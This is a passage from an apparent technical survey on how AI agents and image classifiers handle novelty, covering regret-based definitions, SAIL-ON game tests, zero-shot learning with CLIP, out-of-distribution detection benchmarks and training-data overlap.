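None of these names tells us whether the camera did any harm. For that, Boult and colleagues use regret, the loss $\ell$ from the action taken minus the loss from the best available action $a^*$:

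$$R(w, a) = \ell(w, a) - \ell(w, a^*)$$

Suppose a wrong dose means a loss of 10 units for the vet, and asking a person to check the picture means a loss of 1. If the camera system labels the zebra a horse and the vet relies on that label, the regret is 9. If a farmer relies on the same label to order hay, the regret is about 0. A novelty that causes the agent almost no regret is a managed novelty, even if the agent never noticed it.

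Regret also depends on the standard of comparison. World regret compares the agent with an oracle that knows the true state of the world, while observation regret compares it with the best decision anyone could make from the same observations. For the distant zebra, "horse" is the best answer the picture supports, so the observation regret is 0, but the vet's world regret is still 9. Boult and colleagues call a case in which the two regrets differ greatly a nuisance novelty, and advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them, because otherwise a test would penalize the agent for missing something its camera could not capture. Despite the name, an irrelevant change of background is not a nuisance novelty, since it causes no regret by either standard if the agent ignores it.

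### Gravity and a sideways force

Boult and colleagues tried out the theory on CartPole, a simple simulated task in which a cart carries a hinged pole. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It has to keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed, but not the strength of gravity, the pole's length or any outside force on the cart.

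Boult and colleagues' agent simulates both possible pushes one step ahead and chooses the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. The simulation uses fixed values, such as 9.8 for gravity and 0 for sideways force. Boult and colleagues then changed the world without changing these values. They used the error in the agent's predictions as a measure of dissimilarity.

The agent balanced the pole just as well after moderate changes in gravity, pole length or the strength of the push, even though its simulations were now wrong. It failed only when these values were extreme, for example when the push was too weak to counter gravity. But it did worse the further a steady sideways force on the cart was from the assumed value of 0.

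When the pole tips to the right, the cart has to move right to get back underneath it. Stronger gravity makes the pole fall faster, but the agent should still push right. If an outside force is already driving the cart to the right, however, another push to the right may overshoot, and the agent should probably push left. The sideways force therefore changes which push is best, while stronger gravity mostly changes only what happens after the push. By the theory's definitions, both changes are novel, but only the sideways force causes regret and is worth learning about.

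The result also depends on the available actions. An agent with only two possible pushes can predict quite wrongly what will happen and still choose the correct push. An agent that also had to choose how hard to push would probably need to know about gravity.

### Monopoly and the size of a change

Regret measures the effect of the two repaintings of the Monopoly board more exactly. Suppose a program owns Boardwalk but not Park Place, and always waits for the complete pair before building. If only Boardwalk turns lime-green, building at once might give a 40% chance of winning and waiting 25%, so the program's regret would be 15 percentage points. If both squares turn lime-green, twice as many have changed, but waiting is still correct, so the regret is 0.

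Kejriwal and Thomas add the condition that the program must be able to read a colour it has not encountered before. A program that crashes on the word "lime-green" would lose in both cases. Some of the harm from a change can therefore come from how engineers built the program rather than from the game.

In a public demonstration, they also let visitors repaint every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. This left two colour groups instead of eight, so most players were unlikely to complete one. None of the four kinds of agent could adapt. Often one player bought Boardwalk and another Park Place, and neither would sell. Since each player collected $200 on every trip round the board, the game could go on forever.

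New objects, such as a third die in Monopoly, can also matter indirectly. Boardwalk is two squares beyond Park Place, so with two dice a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next. With three dice, the lowest roll is 3, so the chance is zero. Players become less likely to land on two properties of the same group one after another, which makes colour groups less profitable, while the railroads remain a good source of income. A good player would notice the third die immediately, but would still have to work out that it makes the railroads a relatively better investment.

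Other researchers sort changes by their effect on the solution. *NovGrid* (2022), a set of tools for adding unexpected changes to small grid worlds with doors and keys, distinguishes barrier novelties, which make the best solution longer, from shortcut novelties, which make it shorter, and delta novelties, which do neither. A door that no longer needs a key is a shortcut, and so, in effect, is the lone lime-green Boardwalk. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses the same categories and mentions a door that comes to need a different key. If the new key is as close as the old one, the best solution stays the same length, but an agent that keeps fetching the old key will never get through. The length of the solution therefore does not fully show how much an agent has to learn.

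### Changes that show only when the agent acts

The colour of a Monopoly property is visible, but researchers can also change attributes that are not. In Angry Birds, a video game in which players launch birds from a slingshot at pigs in structures of wood, ice and stone, they can make a block heavier, bouncier or more slippery without changing how it looks. No detector could discover such a change from a picture of the level before the first shot.

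*The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for predicting how hard such changes should be to notice. The method finds the objects that a bird can reach, predicts which others will move after a hit, and checks whether the movement would reveal the change. A change in friction shows when a block slides but not when it falls. If no available shot can move the altered object in a revealing way, no player can detect the change.

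They tested these predictions on 20 people. After ten normal levels, each person played 15 altered ones, in which pigs fell more slowly, wood was four times as bouncy or stone was much harder to destroy. People noticed all three changes most often in the levels rated easy and least often in those rated hard. Everyone noticed the slow pigs in the easy levels, and nobody did in the hard ones. The change to the pigs was the same each time, so whether players noticed it depended on how the level was arranged and what they could do there. Researchers can't compare detection scores from different levels unless they take this into account.

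Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built *NovPhy*, a larger set of tests that covers recovery as well as detection. They created one change for each of the eight SAIL-ON types and combined each change with five physical situations, such as rolling and sliding. They tested 47 people and 11 computer agents. The table gives the share of altered tasks that people and two versions of one agent solved after some practice. Both versions use a neural network that learned the normal game by trial and error. One keeps its old strategy, and the other has an added component for adapting to change.

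| Change | People | Fixed network | Adaptive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| An upward air current grows stronger | 78% | 7% | 56% |
| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 75% |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity reverses | 92% | 0% | 1% |

The fixed network did best with the new colour, the change that least affected what a player should do. It almost always failed with the stronger current and the magnetic blocks, neither of which is visible before a shot. The adaptive network recovered well from both, so it could use the results of its shots to learn what was not visible in the picture.

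The comparison with people needs some care because the networks had 40 altered tasks and people had only four, and the scores come from the second half of each set. Gamage and colleagues also told the networks when the change began. On the other hand, the adaptive network used a supplied planner to aim, and that planner assumed normal gravity and a slingshot on the left, which explains the network's failures in the last two rows. Each altered task also required a different solution from its normal counterpart, so the colour result does not isolate the effect of colour.

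### Measuring detection and recovery

A SAIL-ON trial starts with normal games or images and switches to altered ones at a point unknown to the agent. Suppose a Monopoly trial has 40 games and the board changes at game 10. An agent that first reports a change in game 13 has detected it correctly after a delay of three games. An agent that reports a change in game 6 has raised a false alarm, and the trial no longer counts as correctly detected, whatever the agent reports later. Holder and colleagues list three measures of detection: the share of trials with a correct detection, the average delay in those trials, and the share of trials with a false alarm.

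Two ratios measure how well the agent performs after the change. Both compare it with a baseline, a strong agent that has no means of adapting. If $P_\alpha$ is the performance of the new agent and $P_\beta$ that of the baseline, the ratios are

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

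Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the new agent after the change with the baseline before it, so a value of 1 means a return to the old standard. Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change, and a value of 0.5 means that they do equally well. Three invented cases, with performance as the share of games won, show why the programme needed both:

| Case | Baseline before | Baseline after | New agent after | NRP | PTI |
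|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change hurts the baseline, and the new agent copes | 50% | 20% | 45% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| The change is harmless | 50% | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| The change ruins both agents | 50% | 1% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.67 |

NRP cannot distinguish the first two cases, although the new agent offers an advantage only in the first. PTI is nearly the same in the first and third cases, although the new agent loses almost every game in the third.

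Evaluators also calculate both ratios for the first 10% of the altered games, and PTI for the last 10%. An agent that starts badly but learns quickly will have a low early score and a high late one, while an agent that never depended on the changed attribute will score well from the start.

### What the programme learned

Holder and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents with no means of adapting did well because their approach did not rely on the details that had changed. Teams also developed ways for agents to describe the type of change, but this did not significantly help the agents adapt. These results do not support the sequence that the early categories and the detection measures suggest, in which an agent detects a change, identifies its type and then adapts.

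In CartPole, an agent that has the wrong value for gravity and never discovers the error can still keep the pole up. People can also adapt to a change without noticing it. In the Angry Birds tests by Gamage and colleagues, people noticed 96% of the changes, usually on the first altered task. They were least likely to notice the stronger air current when a single direct shot could solve the task, since they only had to adjust their aim slightly. In that case, those who missed the change adapted as well as those who noticed it.

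The lesson seems weaker for changes that require a new response. In some other Angry Birds tasks, people who took longer to notice a change also tended to do worse. This correlation does not establish that late detection caused the poor results, because weak players might also be slower to notice changes, but it suggests that the value of detection varies with the change.

The lesson also applies less well to image recognition. A game-playing agent gets feedback as it acts, such as a missed shot or a rent payment, and can experiment to learn more. A classifier that labels a zebra "horse" gets no such feedback from the photograph. Holder and colleagues point out that agents in perceptual tasks must get feedback from outside, for example by requesting labels for novel images. To request labels, the classifier must first identify which images need them.

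The programme did not achieve one of DARPA's original aims, a theory of novelty with numerical measures of how much difficulty a change would cause. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is still no clear way to measure difficulty in advance, partly because it depends heavily on the agent's abilities. Pinto and colleagues predicted difficulty fairly successfully, but only the difficulty of noticing a change, and only in a single game whose physics they knew completely.

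### Judging a change before it does harm

This conclusion strengthens an obvious objection to the approach. If a change matters only when it causes regret, an agent may not know that the change mattered until it has suffered the harm. Boult and colleagues accept much of this, writing that "we cannot know the risk of an unknown item until it becomes known". They assign regret after the fact, and only an oracle with full knowledge of the world can calculate world regret exactly. Such a definition seems of little use to a car that has to decide now whether to brake.

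Part of the reply is that the definition is a standard for judging agents, and an agent does not have to calculate it while acting. Failure detection is similar, since its definition uses the true label, which the detector never sees. Before anyone relies on an agent, evaluators can change gravity in a simulator, measure the regret and find out which changes the agent must handle. This works only for changes that somebody has thought of.

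Boult and colleagues define novelty by dissimilarity and use regret only to sort the results, so an agent can also get a warning before any harm occurs. But their dissimilarity measures depend on the task too, so someone must decide in advance which differences count. Boult and colleagues advise caution in this choice, since a new state of the world may affect the task in unpredictable ways. If a designer gave colour no weight in Monopoly because it had never varied, the agent could not recognise the lime-green Boardwalk as new.

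The best reply, in my judgement of the examples above, is available to agents that know the rules or can experiment cheaply.

 

A Monopoly player who understands why colours matter can see without painful experience that a lone lime-green property is ready for building. An Angry Birds player can use one bird to find out how a block behaves. Neither approach helps a pilot who learns that missiles have a longer range only when one arrives, or someone who tests an unfamiliar mushroom by eating it.

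Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues set a more ambitious goal in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*. They want systems to be antifragile, meaning they improve through adverse events, as an immune system does. Such a system would learn from the harm one surprise caused and handle the next one better, if it survived the first.

Molineaux and colleagues raise the separate difficulty that if novelty depends on an agent's experience, the same change may be new to one agent and familiar to another, so a test cannot compare the two fairly. They therefore define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is acting in them. Evaluators can still combine the two approaches by using the difference between environments to give every agent the same test, and then using regret to judge how much the change mattered to each one.

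## The view that broad training on images and text reduces both problems

A classifier trained on three kinds of farm animal will encounter something new almost at once. Advocates of broad training expect both problems to be rarer for a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, because it has probably already processed zebras, ink drawings of zebras and cows on beaches. If the network also connects pictures with words, a farmer who wants the camera to recognise zebras can type "zebra" instead of collecting and labelling photographs.

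### Recognising a class from a list of attributes

The idea of teaching a class by describing it is older than web-scale training. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) pointed out that there are tens of thousands of kinds of object, but researchers had labelled pictures of very few. They replaced the missing pictures with a list of attributes, such as shape and colour. A program that has learned "hooves" from horses and "stripes" from tigers can look for an animal with both. Their dataset had more than 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, and a table of how strongly people associate each animal with each of 85 attributes.

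The program learns one small classifier per attribute and then combines their outputs. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write the rule as

$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

Here $a_m^c$ is the value that attribute $m$ has for class $c$, such as "has stripes" for zebras and "has no stripes" for donkeys. The numerator is the probability that the picture $x$ shows that value, and the denominator is how common the value is among the training classes. Suppose the attribute classifiers give a picture a 90% probability of stripes and an 80% probability of hooves, and each attribute occurs in half the training classes. "Zebra" scores (0.9/0.5) × (0.8/0.5), or 2.88. "Donkey", which has hooves but no stripes, scores (0.1/0.5) × (0.8/0.5), or 0.32, so the program answers "zebra" even though it never trained on a picture of one.

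Later methods learned a single score for how well a picture and a description match:

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^\top W \phi(y)$$

The vector $\theta(x)$ holds the picture's features, $\phi(y)$ holds the attributes of class $y$, and training adjusts the matrix $W$ so that the correct class's attributes get the highest score. Adding a class requires only a new $\phi(y)$.

### The bias towards seen classes

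Researchers call this task zero-shot learning because the system gets no labelled pictures of the new classes. They call those classes unseen and the training classes seen. In the original tests, every picture showed an unseen class, and the system could choose only among unseen classes. In real use, pictures can show seen classes, such as horses, as well as unseen ones, such as zebras, so generalised zero-shot tests include both and allow every label as an answer.

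Xian and colleagues ran both tests on an animal dataset with 40 seen classes and 10 unseen ones. The first column of figures gives accuracy on unseen classes when the system can choose only from those classes' labels. The other columns give results for the generalised test.

| Method | Unseen, only unseen labels allowed | Unseen, all labels allowed | Seen, all labels allowed | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
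| One classifier per attribute | 46.1% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 0.0% |
| Matching score (DEVISE) | 59.7% | 17.1% | 74.7% | 27.8% |
| Matching score (ALE) | 62.5% | 14.0% | 81.8% | 23.9% |

The attribute classifiers identified the right unseen animal almost half the time when the choices included only unseen animals, but almost never when the choices also included the seen animals. The likely reason is that training repeatedly raised the score of "horse" for pictures with hooves and a long muzzle, but no picture ever raised the score of "zebra". Because zebras have most of the features the system learned to associate with horses, it would tend to label them as horses.

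An ordinary average would hide this failure. The harmonic mean of the accuracy on seen classes, $S$, and on unseen classes, $U$, is

$$H = \frac{2SU}{S + U}$$

A system with 80% accuracy on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones has an ordinary average of 50%, the same as a system with 50% on both. But its harmonic mean is only 32%, while the balanced system's is 50%. If accuracy on unseen classes falls to zero, so does the harmonic mean.

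The harmonic mean describes a system at only one setting. Subtracting a constant from the score of every seen class shifts some answers to unseen classes, so varying the constant produces many pairs of seen-class and unseen-class accuracies. The area under the curve through these pairs (AUSUC) summarizes all of them. *Predicting Visual Exemplars of Unseen Classes for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) describes AUSUC as more complete but less simple than the harmonic mean.

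By 2021 the bias was smaller but still present. *Learning Robust Visual-semantic Mapping for Zero-shot Learning* (2021) reports 42.8% accuracy on unseen classes and 69.7% on seen ones, for a harmonic mean of 53.0%. Checking whether a picture shows a new class before naming the class can help somewhat, so systems that could name new classes still needed to detect them. When Xian and colleagues added a novelty detector to one method on the animal dataset, its accuracy on unseen classes rose from 0.5% to 8.7%, and its accuracy on seen classes fell by only one point.

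These methods also failed at scale. Xian and colleagues trained them on 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested them on about 20,000 others, using word statistics instead of attribute lists. The best method was right less than 1% of the time.

### How CLIP classifies from text prompts

CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, replaced the attribute list with ordinary sentences and was trained on far more data. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million captioned pictures. One of CLIP's two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Each training step takes 32,768 pictures and their captions, which allow more than a billion pairings, and adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the false ones. Cosine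 similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

To build a classifier with CLIP, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a horse." The text network turns each sentence into numbers, and the image network does the same for the picture. CLIP computes the similarity between the picture and each sentence, divides each similarity by a small number called the temperature, and applies softmax.

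Suppose a photograph of a zebra has similarities of 0.24 with the sentence for "horse", 0.20 with "cow" and 0.19 with "sheep". Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 24, 20 and 19, and softmax then assigns "horse" 97.6%. With only these three names on the list, CLIP must choose among them, like any other closed classifier. If the user adds "A photo of a zebra." and its similarity is 0.30, "zebra" gets 99.7% without any retraining.

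CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, matching the original ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures, and CLIP used none of those labels. An earlier attempt to classify ImageNet from text had reached 11.5%.

The wording of a label affects accuracy. The bare label "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before each label and another 3.5 by averaging 80 different phrasings.

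A typed label is useful only if the training captions linked that word to the right appearance. CLIP was weak at recognising traffic signs, counting objects and finding tumours in tissue samples. On one flower dataset and one satellite image dataset, it did worse than a classifier trained on the same features with one labelled picture per class. But on Stanford Cars, it beat a classifier trained on ResNet-50 features with the full set of labels by more than 20 points.

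### Scoring a picture that fits no prompt

The farmer can add "zebra" only after somebody has noticed that zebras are turning up. Until then, the system needs a detector. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, propose a score called maximum concept matching, or MCM:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

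Here $s_i(x)$ is the similarity between the picture and the sentence for class $i$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\tau$ is the temperature, set to 1. Computing the score requires the names of the known classes but no training pictures and no examples of unknown classes.

The formula is the maximum softmax probability again, but it works for a different reason here. CLIP's similarities lie in a narrow band, and the highest one alone can be much the same for a familiar picture and a new one. The distance between the highest similarity and the rest separates them better:

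| Photograph | "Horse" | "Cow" | "Sheep" | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in daylight | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.357 |
| Horse at dusk | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.357 |
| Zebra | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.343 |

In these invented figures, dusk lowers all three similarities equally, so the horse's MCM score stays the same even though its highest similarity is now close to the zebra's. A threshold of 0.35 accepts both horses and rejects the zebra. Ming and colleagues prove that, above a certain temperature, adding softmax cannot increase the share of new pictures that the detector wrongly accepts. They assume that a new picture's similarities, apart from the highest, are close together.

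MCM had an average AUROC of 91.5% with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known ones, and 99.4% with 101 kinds of food. The new pictures in these tests came from collections of wildlife, scenes and textures, which look little like food, so the second figure is little evidence of how well MCM would detect an unfamiliar dish.

### ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) built harder tests for detectors of this kind. For ImageNet-X, they grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 558 parent concepts and split each group between known and new classes, giving 500 of each. For example, the dalmatian is a known class and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is a new one. Both halves come from the same photograph collection, so a detector can't rely on differences in style or camera to tell them apart.

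ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to three more collections: ImageNetV2, the renditions in ImageNet-R and the damaged photographs in ImageNet-C. Known and new classes both appear in changed styles. Noda and colleagues tested nine CLIP-based detectors, and the table shows the AUROC for four of them. The first column of figures is for the older kind of test, in which the new classes are distant from the known ones.

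| Detector | Distant new classes | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 81.0% | 75.1% |

The last three also compare each picture with extra labels or prompts that stand for things outside the list. If a picture of a zebra matches one of these better than it matches "horse", the detector can reject the picture. NegLabel was the best of the nine on distant classes but came second to last on ImageNet-X, so a good result on the older test is a poor reason to choose a detector for closely related classes.

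CLIP's training pairs very probably included many pictures of Great Pyrenees, so unfamiliarity with the breed is unlikely to explain these results. The detector has only 500 class names, and a Great Pyrenees resembles several of those classes. If someone added its name, CLIP could compare the two breeds directly. Broad training has helped much more with teaching a new class than with noticing that one is missing.

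Changed styles lowered the AUROC of all nine detectors by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The drop was generally larger for detectors trained on a few ordinary photographs of each known class. The ranking stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so no detector gained much from being unusually robust to style.

Two further tests used camera-trap and satellite pictures from actual applications. The best AUROC was 78.7% on the camera-trap pictures and 56.4%, close to chance, on satellite images of facilities such as airports, taken in different years. Further training that adjusted the prompts with 16 labelled pictures per class raised accuracy on known animals at familiar camera sites from 7.6% to 40.8%, but lowered the AUROC of the same score from 76.4% to 71.4%. This is another exception to the link between ordinary accuracy and the detection of new classes.

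### Grouping classes that have no name yet

A detector leaves the farmer with rejected pictures, and typing a label works only for someone who knows what the pictures show. Category discovery sorts such pictures into unnamed groups. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which the system gets some labelled pictures of known classes and a larger unlabelled collection that mixes known and new classes. The system has to assign every unlabelled picture to a known class or a new group.

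The method starts from a network trained without labels on ImageNet pictures. Further training pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same picture, and of pictures that share a label. The system then places one centre in feature space for each expected class. It assigns each unlabelled picture to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Labelled pictures always stay with their own class.

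The groups have no names, so scoring requires a way to match them with the true classes. The score uses whichever one-to-one matching gives the most correct pictures:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{p}\,\bigl|\{\,i : p(g_i) = c_i\,\}\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of unlabelled pictures, $g_i$ is the group of picture $i$, $c_i$ is its true class, and $p$ is a matching of groups to classes. The vertical bars give the number of pictures whose group is matched to their true class. Suppose there are four pictures of horses, three of zebras and three of donkeys, where horses are a known class and the other two are new. The system puts the horses and donkeys in one group and the zebras in another, and leaves a third group empty. The best matching assigns the first group to "horse" and the second to "zebra", so seven of the ten pictures are correct. Accuracy is 100% on the known class and 50%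 on the new ones.

Evaluators have to compute the matching once for all the pictures, which *ProtoGCD* (2025) describes as standard. If they matched known and new classes separately, the first group could count as "horse" for the horses and as "donkey" for the donkeys, and the system would score 100% on both without telling them apart. Even with a single matching, the separate accuracies for known and new classes depend partly on which group it happens to assign to each class, so *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) treats overall accuracy as the most important result.

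Vaze and colleagues' method scored 97.9% on known classes and 88.2% on new ones on CIFAR-10. It did much worse on closely related classes, scoring 56.6% on known and 48.7% on new classes of birds, and 57.6% and 29.9% on car models. A competing method adapted from earlier work scored 70.5% on the known cars but only 18.6% on the new ones, so the bias towards seen classes appears here too.

These results assume that the system knows how many classes there are. To estimate the number, Vaze and colleagues tried different numbers of groups and kept the number that best reproduced the labelled classes. This gave the correct number for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but 231 instead of 200 for the birds and 520 instead of 683 for a collection of dried plants.

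The right number of groups also depends on the purpose. As they point out, someone could sort the same photographs of cars by manufacturer, model or variant, and the system can learn which is wanted only from the labelled examples. A person still has to look at each group and decide whether it is worth a name. Even so, the grouping could save botanists a lot of work. Vaze and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80,000 plant species are left to discover and that botanists take roughly 35 years to get from collecting a plant to describing its species.

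### Removing test-like pictures from the training data

The argument about changed attributes must be tested separately. In Averly and Chao's comparison, CLIP was far more accurate than a ResNet-50 on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but less accurate on ordinary photographs. CLIP may have learned features that carry over to unfamiliar styles, or it may simply have trained on many paintings and sketches.

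OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training pictures, so researchers have retrained the same design on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION for near-duplicates of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet's classes. They found near-duplicates for 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no similar picture in LAION.

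To remove this advantage, they found the picture in ImageNet's training set that was most similar to each sketch, then deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to that sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. A new CLIP trained on the rest was 44.8% accurate on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the deletion. Networks trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on photographs would be expected to reach about 14%. Close matches between training and test pictures therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's lead.

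But the deletion had left other pictures in the same style. If a sketch of a dog was removed, sketches of cats and less similar sketches of dogs remained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reduced collection still contained about 11 million renditions, its term for sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures.

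For the second experiment, they labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions. They set it strictly, so that about 98% of the pictures it called photographs really were. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed pictures in the wrong style from the test sets. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests for CLIP networks that each trained on 57 million pictures:

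| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The random sample also contained many pictures that the classifier could not place in either style. These might have contributed to its lead, but they are unlikely to be the main cause, because adding clear renditions was enough to match the random sample (middle row).

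Collecting more photographs did not close the gap. On most rendition tests, the network trained only on photographs had about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on a random sample, whether the training set had 4 million pictures or 57 million. Training on more photographs did reduce the number of renditions a network needed to reach a given accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same pattern in larger models and for other changes of style, but they tested only one fairly small design and one boundary between styles.

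The two experiments are compatible, because CLIP seems to need training images in the test image's style but does not need any that closely resemble the test image. It may be able to recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of other things, a possibility the first experiment left open. Broad training therefore helps with changed attributes largely because it leaves few of them new to the model. This is still useful to the farmer, who needs the camera to recognise a drawing of a cow, whatever the reason it can. Broad training protects much less against changes that are rare even on the web, such as the stickers and mosaics of LAION-C.

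### What "unseen" can mean

Leaks of this kind began well before CLIP. Xian and colleagues noticed that 6 of the 10 "unseen" animals in the usual test, including the giant panda and the hippopotamus, were among the 1,000 ImageNet classes used to train the image network. When they chose ten animals outside those classes, the accuracy of ALE, one of the better methods, fell from 80.3% to 62.5%. The replacement animals may have been harder to recognise, but ALE's accuracy hardly changed on the bird dataset, where only one of the 50 unseen classes had leaked.

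With CLIP, the overlap was part of the design. Radford and colleagues gathered their pictures with 500,000 search terms, which included every concept in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes. They say openly that by "zero-shot" they mean a dataset on which CLIP has not trained, not a category it has never encountered. Other researchers use "unseen" and "new" in further senses:

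| Work | What the system lacked | What it may have had |
|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues, revised test | Labelled pictures of the class | A description of the class |
| Radford and colleagues | The test dataset's own training examples | Captioned pictures of its classes |
| Ming and colleagues | The class's name in the list of options | Captioned pictures of the class |
| Vaze and colleagues | Labels for the new classes | Unlabelled pictures of them |
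| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, second experiment | Nearly all renditions | Photographs of the same classes |

A high score in the second row shows that CLIP can do a task without special preparation, but not that it can recognise kinds of objects absent from its training data. The definition in the third row makes sense for a detector, which must keep zebras out of the count of horses whether or not CLIP's training data included zebras.

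A class known only from its attributes can also become a seen class once pictures of it arrive. Kuchibhotla, Malagi and colleagues (2022) study this change in *Unseen Classes at a Later Time?*. To avoid forgetting the classes it learned earlier, their system generates artificial features of them and trains on these along with the new pictures. Developers who retrain a model on fresh web pictures cause the same change without recording it, so a benchmark of "new" classes may no longer test whether the model can recognize classes it hasn't seen.

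Anyone can search LAION for sketches or zebras, but if a developer does not disclose the training data, outsiders cannot count near-duplicates or remove a style and retrain. They have to test on objects that the data could not have contained, such as a product that first went on sale after the developer collected the pictures. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a new model of car shares nearly all its features with older ones. An attribute such as a drawing style usually has no date of invention, so outsiders usually cannot test it this way.

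Many of the multimodal models in use in 2026 reply in free text, so they could answer "none of these" without a separate detector, and the figures for CLIP are a poor guide to how often they do. A useful test would be to show a model zebras, ask whether each is a horse, a cow or a sheep, and count how often it rejects all three. The test would also need ordinary horses, since a model that always rejects the options would otherwise get a perfect score. Another test would be to show a horse painted blue and ask for both the animal and its colour. A model that answers "horse" and "brown" has the class right, but may have taken the colour from what is usual for horses instead of from the picture.

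Whether the model trained on zebras matters to anyone using the result to predict how the model will handle the next unfamiliar animal, but not to someone who only wants the animals counted correctly.

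## Whether the line between a new class and a changed attribute can be drawn

The zebra was a new class because the camera had no label for it. But a label can have a narrow or a broad meaning. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues describe a classifier that has only the classes "dog" and "vehicle" and is given a picture of a cat. Going by the labels, the cat belongs to a new class, and the system should reject it. But the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is one more animal and only its appearance has changed. They call this a semantically-grounded covariate shift.

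We cannot tell from the training pictures which reading is right. "Dog", "mammal", "animal" and "furry thing" all divide a thousand pictures of dogs and a thousand of vehicles the same way, and adding another million pictures of dogs and vehicles would not change that.

Comparing two lists of class names can separate a new class from a changed attribute only if both lists use the names in the same sense. This is awkward for the view that the distinction is a fact about the data, which anyone can check by comparing the lists. Failure detection has the same problem, because whether the classifier is right about the cat depends on whether its first label means "dog" or "animal".

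### Opposite answers for an unseen breed

Researchers have built tests on both readings. ImageNet-X, by Noda and colleagues, uses the narrow reading, so a detector whose known classes include the dalmatian should reject a Great Pyrenees. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) also splits the ImageNet classes under each parent concept, but it uses the parent concepts as the labels. A classifier that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers should therefore call a dalmatian a dog rather than reject it.

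Most classifiers did poorly on this test too, with accuracy usually falling by more than 30%. People saw two groups of pictures without names and had to assign pictures of unseen kinds to one group or the other. Their accuracy fell only slightly. On the same two-way task, the best network did better than people on familiar kinds but worse on unseen ones.

The task also affects what counts as background. Ahmed and Courville (2019) write in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that "[c]ontext determines semantic factors". A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should just report the bed. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, make a similar point about a learner whose "animal" class has contained only dogs and chickens. A tiger is new to this learner,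 but it can still join the existing class if that suits the application.

### What the labels allow a classifier to notice

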